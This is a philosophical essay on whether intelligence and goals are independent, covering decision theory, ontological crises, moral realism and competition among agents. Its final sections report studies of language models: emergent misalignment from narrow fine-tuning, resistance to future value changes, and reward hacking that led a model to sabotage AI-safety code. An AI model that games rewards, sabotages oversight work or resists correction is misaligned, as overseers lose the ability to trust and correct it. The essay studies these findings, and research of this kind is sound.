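Savage's theorem derives exactly one set of probabilities from an agent's preferences, which seems to contradict all this, but it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The first farmer meets that assumption, because a harvest this farmer values at 2 is worth 2 in either kind of weather. The second farmer does not, because the same harvest is worth 1 to this farmer in a rainy season and 2 in a dry one. Decision theorists call the second farmer's utilities state-dependent.

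None of Savage's axioms excludes such redescriptions. The axiom that comes closest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls State Neutrality, requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. The second farmer does this, because halving all the rainy-season utilities leaves their order unchanged. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that such redescriptions satisfy every axiom that the original satisfies. It quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a "convention" that the axioms don't imply. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, observed choices could not refute this convention either.

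The convention doesn't even give a single answer until somebody decides what counts as the same outcome. Baccelli's example uses two currencies, but it also works with coins and grain. Suppose a silver coin buys two sacks of grain after a rainy season but only one after a dry season, and a farmer is indifferent between winning a coin if it rains and winning a coin if it doesn't. An economist who assumes that a coin always has the same utility will conclude that the farmer thinks rain is 50% likely. An economist who instead assumes that a sack of grain always has the same utility will treat the farmer as indifferent between two sacks if it rains and one if it doesn't, and will conclude that the farmer thinks rain is only 33% likely.

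One could avoid the assumption by treating a harvest in a rainy season and the same harvest in a dry season as different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats lemonade in hot weather and lemonade in cold weather as different outcomes, because people enjoy it more on hot days. But Savage requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which would then include an act that leads to lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

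In her example of the trade-off, Taylor raises the probability of certain worlds and reduces the utility of what happens in them. Her new utility function therefore depends on the world as well as the outcome. Savage's convention rules out such a function unless the outcome already includes the relevant facts about the world.

The two descriptions can also imply different preferences if the agent can influence which state occurs, an idea that Baccelli traces to work by the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961. Suppose that seeding the clouds costs nothing and would raise the first farmer's probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4. Rice with seeding is then worth 5 to the first farmer, the same as millet without it, so the first farmer is indifferent between these plans. The second farmer prefers millet without seeding, whatever they believe about the effects of seeding, because it is worth 3.33 to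 them and rice is worth at most 3 in any weather.

This test assumes that the value of a harvest doesn't also depend on whether the farmer seeded the clouds. Without some such assumption, the ambiguity returns. Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes reveal the beliefs of agents who don't maximise expected utility, even if they have no influence over events. He thinks the problem has no solution for agents who maximise expected utility and have no such influence.

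### Jeffrey and Bolker's alternative

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that treats acts, states and outcomes alike, as propositions. An agent can therefore assign a probability to "I will take the left path" just as it does to "it will rain". *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* recommends this theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about, partly because it doesn't require them to rank acts they consider impossible.

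In this theory, an agent's preferences leave even more room for trading probability against utility. Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* gives the example of a traveller who is choosing between two paths and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. Before deciding, the traveller also thinks they are equally likely to take either path.

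If the average utility of everything that could happen is set at 0, the following rule gives a new description with the same preferences:

P′ = P × (1 + kV) and V′ = V / (1 + kV)

Here P is a proposition's probability, V is its utility and k is a constant. The product PV stays the same. The table uses k = −0.5.

| What happens | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
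| Left, city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right, badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

On the original figures, going left is worth 0.25 on average and going right is worth −0.25. On the new figures they are worth 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller goes left in either case. But on the new figures the traveller's choice is also evidence about the world, a strange feature that Demski also found when he worked through a similar change. The chance that the city exists is now 29% if the traveller goes left and 67% if they go right, whereas on the original figures it was 50% either way.

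Probabilities must stay positive, which limits the constant k. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, so must k. If utilities had no upper or lower limit, only k = 0 would work, and the probabilities would be unique. In the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, one contributor mentions this way of restoring uniqueness and another, which is to treat judgements about which propositions are more probable as basic facts about the agent, alongside its preferences. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that without such additions, preferences do not determine a single probability function. The alternatives can disagree even about which of two things is more likely. On the original figures, the traveller is as likely to reach the city as the badlands, but on the new ones, the badlands are three times as likely as the city.

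Demski thinks that axioms like Savage's are cheating when they exclude such redescriptions. A reader of his post preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent belief before introducing utility. Jaynes's approach is reasonable if there is evidence about an agent's beliefs besides its choices, such as its predictions. A traveller who sincerely says that the city is as likely as the badlands gives us reason to reject the new figures, even though they fit every choice.

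### Which part is the planner?

The farmers and the traveller choose well by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. They ask whether someone who knew an agent's complete policy could work out which reward function and planner produced it.

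Beliefs and goals cannot be separated from behaviour alone, because every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner (a rule that turns a reward function into a policy). Suppose a farmer always plants millet. The farmer might want a large harvest and be good at getting one, or might want the smallest possible harvest and always choose the worst way to get it. Reversing both the planner and the reward always leaves the policy unchanged. More crudely, the farmer might have a planner that plants millet whatever the reward is, or might be rewarded simply for doing whatever the farmer does.

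Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. Suppose the shortest program that specifies any planner and reward producing the farmer's policy is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and a little more code can turn the policy into one of the crude explanations. If that code takes 300 bits, the crude explanation is at most 300 bits longer than the shortest one. The reversed explanation is also only slightly longer than the original.

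They argue less formally that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer. It would have to include exact facts about the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone can't supply these facts. Like the Legg–Hutter measure, the result depends on the programming language, and it assumes one in which the conversions are short.

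People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that observation alone can't supply them. Without such assumptions, a helper acting on someone else's behalf could make large errors, because any policy it adopts will fall short by at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function.

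### What happens when someone changes the goal

An agent can have definite parts even if people can describe it in several ways. Similarly, a rectangle has sides of definite length even if someone who knows only that its area is 12 can't tell whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

Suppose two programs run identical farms. One stores the first farmer's probabilities and utilities, and the other stores the second's. They have always made the same choices. Their owner now wants straw instead of grain, and replaces each program's utilities with the number of bales produced. Rice gives 3 bales in a rainy season and none in a dry one, while millet gives none in a rainy season and 4 in a dry one. The first program, which has a 1/2 probability of rain, calculates an expected 1.5 bales from rice and 2 from millet, so it plants millet. The second program, which still has a 2/3 probability of rain,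 calculates 2 from rice and 1.33 from millet, so it plants rice.

The owner could therefore easily change either program's goal, and the change reveals a difference that the programs' earlier choices had hidden. Taylor's first premise is true, but her conclusion doesn't follow from it. She anticipates part of this objection. She notes that one could say utilities are orthogonal, as is one component of belief, such as the prior, and that only the other components improve with thought. But she doubts that beliefs can be divided in that way.

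The example does support the weaker conclusion that selecting programs only by their results at one goal could easily produce machines whose beliefs lead to good results with their original utilities but worse results with others. If rain really comes half the time, the second program was as good as the first at growing grain, because its low utilities for rainy seasons made up for its mistaken odds. Selecting for grain alone would therefore not favour the first program over the second. With the new goal, nothing makes up for the mistaken odds, and the second program gets 1.5 bales a year on average instead of 2.

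Taylor thinks beliefs and goals are even harder to separate in human brains. Some parts of the brain that seem to hold values may work more like learned scores for actions, which combine how much a person wants a result with how likely the action is to produce it. She also points out that people acquire many of their values through language, and that argument and reflection can change how they act. If she is right, a surgeon looking for the part of the brain that contains a person's goals might not find one. This is evidence against easy retargeting in humans, but it leaves open whether somebody could build a machine that keeps beliefs and goals separate.

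Keeping beliefs and goals separate may be harder than it looks. Taylor describes designs that search through enormous numbers of programs for one that does a task well, such as prediction. The search may find what researchers call an optimisation daemon, a program with aims of its own that does the task well and uses its position to take over. Taylor concludes, without offering a proof, that any division between beliefs and goals that survives a powerful search will look very different from the obvious one. A reader replied, also without proof, that a designer could add defences, rather like an immune system, and was confident that they would work.

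### Agents that fall short of the ideal

Taylor puts more weight on an argument about limited agents:

1. Exact Bayesian inference and expected utility maximisation take too much computation in complex environments.
2. Agents with little intelligence therefore have beliefs and preferences that are far from the Bayesian ideal.
3. Very intelligent agents come close to the ideal, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences.
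4. Therefore an agent's intelligence and its preferences are not independent.

The second premise has exceptions, such as the penicillin system. A reader raised a different objection, that a limited agent can have a goal it doesn't know how to achieve, as people often do. Taylor replied, and the reader accepted, that an agent must at least be able to represent its goal. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

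The argument's conclusion is mainly about the form of an agent's preferences. Consistency doesn't favour paperclips over shoes, but becoming consistent can change what an agent wants. Suppose an agent prefers shoes to paperclips, paperclips to pins, and pins to shoes. It can become consistent by giving up any one of these preferences. It will then want paperclips most if it gives up the first, pins if it gives up the second, and shoes if it gives up the third. The agent's original preferences don't determine which it should give up, so it has no fixed goal to keep as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals assumes that those goals are already consistent.

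Taylor's model of a limited thinker is logical induction, an algorithm that she helped to develop. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a growing number of small programs bet on statements and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. For example, if the market priced many statements of the form "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at 0.5, a program could sell bets on them and pay out only about 0.1 on average, making about 0.4 per bet. Because the algorithm sets prices so that no program can profit without limit, these prices move towards 0.1 until somebody calculates the digits.

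Some statements can never be proved or refuted. A logical inductor's probabilities for them can settle at almost any values consistent with its other probabilities, so two inductors could run forever and still disagree. In Taylor's terms, beliefs about these statements therefore aren't diagonal. They aren't orthogonal either, because nobody can generally tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and their probabilities keep changing as the inductor finds connections between them and other statements. If a designer represented an agent's utilities with extra symbols in the same system, reasoning would change the agent's judgements about those utilities too.

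A reader objected that strong orthogonality already allows for this, because if the best way to achieve a goal depends on an unprovable statement, that is a difficulty in achieving the goal. Taylor answered that she was arguing against full convergence as well as strong orthogonality.

Whether an agent's goal really changes in such a case depends on how a designer specifies it. Suppose the designer writes a program that takes a complete description of the future and counts the paperclips in it. The agent may have to guess the program's output, and its guesses will change as it thinks, but it is only learning how to achieve its goal, and the program stays the same. If the designer supplies only a symbol and a few incomplete rules about it, the market's prices will fill the gaps, and the agent's further thinking will help decide what it wants. Taylor's argument is strong for agents of this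 second kind. She would say that most real agents are like this, and she is probably right about human beings.

### When the goal's terms disappear

Even a complete counting program has to describe the future in some vocabulary. An agent's ontology is its account of what exists, and a more intelligent agent is likely to replace its ontology with a more accurate one. Taylor argues that intelligence and goals will be correlated because utility functions refer to the things in an ontology.

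de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new model.

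His proposed solution is a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

To find a good map from one model to the other, a computer also looks for a second map in the opposite direction. It adjusts both maps so that, when it uses them to translate between the models, the models' predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations match as closely as possible.

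de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends with the old ends, the second position with the old second and the fourth with the old third. The middle position corresponded about equally to the old second and third. The agent's translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. If its goal had been to stand in the second position, however, the middle position would now be worth about half as much as success. He describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too long with large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and the same possible actions.

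In a harder case, designers who believe in Newton's physics build a paperclip maker and give it the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in existence at the end of the century. It has a workshop on Earth and a factory 1,000 light years away that makes a million paperclips a year. It then learns Einstein's theory of relativity, under which no single moment is the end of the century everywhere. Observers moving at 1% of the speed of light relative to each other disagree by ten years about what is happening "now" at the factory, so they disagree by ten million about how many paperclips it has made.

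The machine might decide that "now" means whatever is simultaneous in its own frame of reference. It could then add ten million paperclips to its count by travelling towards the factory at 1% of the speed of light when the century ends, and it would lose them if it turned round. Or it might always use the Sun's frame of reference, in which case travelling would not change the count. For paperclips in the workshop, both translations agree almost exactly with the old goal. They lead to different plans only in situations that the designers' physics described wrongly.

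Taylor doesn't think any satisfactory general method exists. If a new theory only added detail to an old one, the translation could be exact. A machine that learned that its steel contained carbon could still easily recognise a steel paperclip. But new theories in physics have often contradicted the old ones, so some distortion is unavoidable. In the discussion of her essay, she considered choosing the translation with the least distortion, as de Blanc's method does, but said that the choice of how to measure distortion looks more like a preference than a matter of rationality. One reader thought it was too early to give up, because not having found a method yet is weak evidence that none exists.

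People do seem to manage such translations. A contributor to *Which values are stable under ontology* points out that people kept valuing one another after learning that humans are collections of atoms. They redefined what they valued in the new terms, and the contributor suggests that real values may always survive this way. Another contributor disagrees, saying that coming to believe that everything is physical would significantly change their own values, and that many religious people's values depend on God having a special status.

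Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives axioms for how an agent might systematically revise its preferences when it becomes aware of new outcomes or states, or learns to distinguish them more finely. Under one of his rules, the utilities of certain outcomes change only in their unit and zero point, so the agent's comparisons between those outcomes stay the same. An agent can therefore change its picture of the world without its preferences becoming arbitrary.

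A machine could also keep its old model for situations where that model works, as engineers still use Newton's physics to design bridges. This should be enough for a workshop full of paperclips. Taylor expects paperclips to become a less natural category as an agent's understanding grows, so the goal would take longer to state in the new terms. But a short description of how the new model relates to the old one might supply most of what is needed to restate the goal, and the extra length would then be small compared with the rest of the machine.

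How much translation a goal needs depends on the goal. An agent that maximises a reward signal needs none, because new physics doesn't change its sensor readings. De Blanc considers this option but rejects it for practical purposes, since people want results in the world and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal. The workshop's paperclip maker needs a little translation, and the one with a factory 1,000 light years away needs somewhat more. A machine built to save souls might learn that souls don't exist, and then be unable to use its intelligence for anything.

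## Whether understanding, competition or training favours some goals

Even if an agent could have almost any goal, capable agents may tend to have particular ones. People can paint their houses any colour, but most houses in a town may still be white because white paint is cheap. An agent might change its goal as it learns what is right, it might lose out to rivals whose goals make them more competitive, or the training that makes it capable might also give it certain goals.

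### From moral facts to moral conduct

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists argue that intelligence would therefore improve an agent's goals:

1. There are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that knows it ought to do something is motivated to do it.
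4. This motivation would outweigh the agent's other goals.
5. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

A Humean denies premise 3, because on Hume's view no belief can motivate an agent without a desire. A Humean could accept that a paperclip maximiser would know every moral fact, but still expect it to keep making paperclips. Premise 4 is also doubtful, since people who feel guilty about eating meat often eat it anyway.

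Realists sometimes defend premise 2 by comparing morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch mathematical facts, but a machine able to outwit humanity would have to know many of them, so perhaps it would discover moral facts too. However, a mistake in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction or a practical failure such as a collapsed bridge, while a paperclip maximiser with consistent beliefs and preferences might never find any such sign that its goal was wrong.

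Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and greater intelligence might not change this preference. He already knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. If his preference is irrational, he won't correct it by learning more about pain or calendars. A realist can answer that reasoning also gives direct insight into what is worth wanting, but this further claim needs its own defence.

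The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues more cautiously that a paperclip maximiser would have to master human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

Philosophers call premise 3 moral internalism. In a 2020 survey cited in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

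Even the strongest internalism may not help the argument. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound moral advice, but not care at all about doing what is right. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine one would include some motivation. Dung points out that a superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

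The argument therefore depends on what it means to know a moral fact. If it means being able to answer moral questions correctly, premise 2 is plausible, but the agent may not care about the answers. If it also means caring, premise 3 is true by definition, but intelligence may not be enough to give an agent this kind of knowledge. A realist needs a single sense of "know" that makes both premises true.

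The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a weaker connection. Learning to notice what matters morally may help an agent learn to notice other things, and vice versa, so a machine without moral abilities might be worse at solving problems in general. He cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. But an agent can notice what matters morally without wanting to act on it, as a successful swindler does when he works out who is lonely or frightened.

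### Two notions of intelligence

A common argument that AI is dangerous combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. If such machines could have any goal, they might have one that leads to human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

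Müller and Cannon think the premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win, or leave the game because someone needs help. In their view, the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has a great deal of instrumental intelligence but is harmless, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about its electricity supply and the people who could switch it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could do this couldn't also ask whether winning at Go was worthwhile.

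Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual story, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not arrive at the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it looks arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the program could consider all these thoughts but need not conclude that they are all true. Intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that belief is false. If "more important" means "leading to more wins", then nothing is more important than winning, and the program will correctly reject the thought that something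 is. If it means something independent of the program's goal, such as what the Ten Commandments require, the program may agree that killing everyone would break the commandments but not care.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness, at least for a program whose only final goal is to win. Thoughts about electricity affect what the program does because they help it win, and thoughts about the Ten Commandments usually don't help. Müller and Cannon consider a similar answer, that a machine might understand morality without being motivated to act on it. They wonder whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all, but the Go program lacks only moral motivation and still has the goal of winning.

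Häggström is less convincing on whether such a goal would last. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He now admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. An agent that judges every change by how many paperclips will result will normally keep its goal, but that doesn't show that capable agents will be built this way.

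People mostly don't have an explicit utility function. They try out different aims in life and sometimes abandon them after reflection. Müller and Cannon treat this flexibility as part of general intelligence, whereas Häggström suspects that it comes from not knowing clearly what we want. Their disagreement matters most for agents that also lack an explicit utility function. It gives some reason to doubt that a very capable agent would keep its original goal, but doesn't identify any goal that such an agent couldn't have.

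Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even then, people might not welcome the resulting goal. If pleasure were the only thing of value, for example, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with an arrangement of matter that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

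### Intelligence as the final goal

Nick Land thinks that intelligence favours the goal of becoming more intelligent, rather than any moral goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had listed several drives that would be useful to almost any advanced AI, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Most writers treat these drives as means, but Land thinks they are the only final goals that really matter, and that the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means, and that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence would outcompete one that served some outside purpose.

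Means can turn into ends. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, and many now want sweet food for its own sake, even when it contains no sugar. But the same process also produced sexual desire, the fear of heights and the love of one's children, so it does not favour intelligence in particular.

Land also offers a variation on the story of Gandhi and the pill, in which the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing would mean trusting something else over intelligence, and that this is self-defeating because any case for refusing must rely on thought. But one can rely on thought without wanting as much of it as possible. A firefighter, for example, can reason that it is time to stop deliberating. Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or work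 out which changes to his values he would welcome before deciding whether to take the pill.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops a better argument for Land's position, based on competition. It argues only that an AI which kept improving itself would be unlikely to remain devoted to a simple goal it had happened to acquire in training. It concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that strange minds are possible, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. It also doesn't predict that the winners of a competition would be kind to people.

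Its reason is the "alignment tax", the extra work of keeping such a goal, which leaves fewer resources for growth. A small tax could decide a very long competition but would hardly affect a short one. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One values intelligence for its own sake and grows by 10% a year. The other is a paperclip maximiser that grows by 9.9% a year because it has to work to maintain its goal. After 20 years, the first agent has 50.5% of their combined resources. It takes about 760 years to have twice as much as the other.

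#### A simple goal with the same means

A patient paperclip maximiser could put everything into research and growth while it had rivals, and start making paperclips only when it was safe. Competitive success depends on what agents do, so this agent would do as well as one that loved intelligence, apart from the resources it used to maintain its goal. An impatient paperclip maximiser would do worse, because it would turn useful steel into paperclips too early. This suggests that competition selects for patience more strongly than for any particular final goal.

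The essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power as means, but replies that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under long reflection, new concepts and unforeseen events. But the desire for intelligence as an end has to pass the same test. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake might keep acquiring more of it when stronger defences would be a better use of its resources. An agent that valued intelligence only as a means would stop at that point. If competition does favour a final goal, that goal is more likely to be survival or growth than intelligence.

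One commenter on the essay noted that ants have been enormously successful without being very intelligent, because they are well suited to their surroundings, and suggested that a world of cheap, quickly changing software might favour similar agents. Another participant replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Both points seem right. Intelligence helps most when agents compete over a wide range of changing conditions, which not every competition involves.

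Land cites the long absence of large, independent brains as biological evidence for his view. He takes it to show that it was very hard for evolution to make a powerful mind serve a purpose other than its own. A simpler explanation is that brains need a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and for most animals a larger brain may not have been worth the extra food.

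#### An early winner

A paperclip maximiser might also defeat all its rivals before small handicaps had time to matter. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux" and admits that it could happen. The paper argues that the winner would still have to think in order to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants.

This shows that the winner would need intelligence, but not that it would come to want intelligence above paperclips. Once it had no rivals, it could not be replaced for being 1% less efficient. Selection might continue among its copies if they varied and some multiplied faster than others. But a machine can check a digital copy against the original far more exactly than an animal can check its offspring, so it might be able to prevent such selection.

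The essay lists five findings that would count against its view:

1. Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets when their concepts change.
2. Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited without drifting towards more general aims.
3. Agents that aim at intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
4. Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
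5. A single AI locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it.

The third is the easiest to test, because researchers could put both kinds of agent in a simulated world. They would have to give the agents equal ability and let them compete long enough for small disadvantages to add up. They would also need to know the agents' goals without inferring them from behaviour, since a patient paperclip maximiser would behave like an agent that wanted intelligence. The fifth would settle the question for practical purposes, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

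### Values that direct attention

Evolution may have tied intelligence to values in another way. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that organisms need values to decide what to pay attention to. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen calls such internal tests "vicarious selectors" because they reject bad choices in place of natural selection. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms work similarly. Together they keep an organism alive without forming a single utility function.

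These tests also make thinking manageable. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. No agent could work out how many paperclips each option would lead to. Heylighen concludes that a mind with a single rigid goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, and that real intelligence needs many values to pick out what is relevant.

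He is right that any intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most of its options, but it doesn't need values that compete with its final goal to do this. Chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ games and easily beat the best human players. They save time using only estimates of how likely each position is to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn to pay attention to steel prices and power cuts because they affect the supply of paperclips.

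Heylighen's account is more persuasive about creatures that evolved. A human mind notices faces, food and danger without being told to, and replacing these habits with ones suited to making paperclips might be very hard. This is a reason to doubt that a human mind would be equally powerful with any goal. It is a much weaker reason to doubt this of a machine that had a goal such as making paperclips from the start and learned what to notice while pursuing it.

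Heylighen thinks language models resemble evolved minds in this respect. The models learn what is relevant from human writing, so they also absorb the values of the people who wrote it. He imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. The paper reports no experiments on this, but other researchers have tested how easily a model's good conduct can be separated from its abilities.

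### What training does to language models

Experiments on trained models are evidence about which goals are likely, not about which are possible. Even a thousand well-behaved models couldn't show that a badly behaved one was impossible, and finding a badly behaved model would show only that one was possible at that level of ability.

Companies train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. Dung regards this as some evidence that goals and abilities are independent, because designers can train a system to be good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as moving in endless circles.

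Dung acknowledges that it is unclear whether this extends to broad abilities. A system rewarded only for bending wire in a closed room would gain nothing from learning economics. To become generally capable, it would need varied tasks, and these might limit the goals it could acquire. A system may also end up pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for, just as evolution selected for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

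#### Do more capable models want the same things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes in words and asked models to choose between pairs. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. They compared the results with each model's score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

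More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, the chance of a circular preference fell below 1%. Models' preferences also became more alike as their test scores rose. The more capable models were less willing to accept future changes to their values, which fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals.

The models had learned from much of the same text, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest is a likely cause of the similarity, so it may not show that intelligence leads different minds to the same values. If twenty students learn from one textbook, the best students will agree most closely because they have learned it most thoroughly. Their agreement doesn't show that the textbook is right, or that equally good students with another book would give the same answers. Companies also train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, which may also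 make their values more alike.

Random errors could produce part of the same pattern. If two models have identical underlying utilities, but the random errors in their answers have the same variance as those utilities, the measured correlation between the models will be about 0.5. If the error variance falls to a ninth of the utility variance, the correlation rises to 0.9, although neither model's values have changed. Since the less capable models were also less consistent, some of the increase in similarity may have come from smaller random errors.

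The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that preferences of this kind largely disappeared when the model could also give a neutral answer. A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm value. To find out whether ability itself makes values converge, researchers would have to train equally capable models on texts that express very different values.

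#### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of extra training can change a model's conduct far beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. On a longer list of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

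A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so extra training on code wasn't enough to cause the change. A model trained on the same flawed code didn't change either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. In those examples the assistant was helping the user rather than deceiving them. The model that did change apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code deceptively, and applied it elsewhere.

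This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that human text makes unethical answers practically impossible. Human text also contains villains, and training on a few thousand examples was enough to make a model behave more like one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Up to 40% of the answers were harmful or hostile, but 99% were still coherent, so the change did not require a less capable model.

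*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of affected models and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the models' conduct. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. So a model's conduct can be fairly easy to redirect, but it seems to move between characters the model had already learned from human writing.

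A model can be trained to behave badly in only one subject, but training doesn't naturally produce this. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) taught a model to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The penalty kept the bad behaviour to medicine, but when they removed it and continued training, the model drifted towards behaving badly in general. This general behaviour also fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the model. Training therefore favoured it because it was easier to reach.

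Ordinary training can have similar effects without any deliberately harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the other misbehaviour, though it still cheated. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine which broader aims the model learned.
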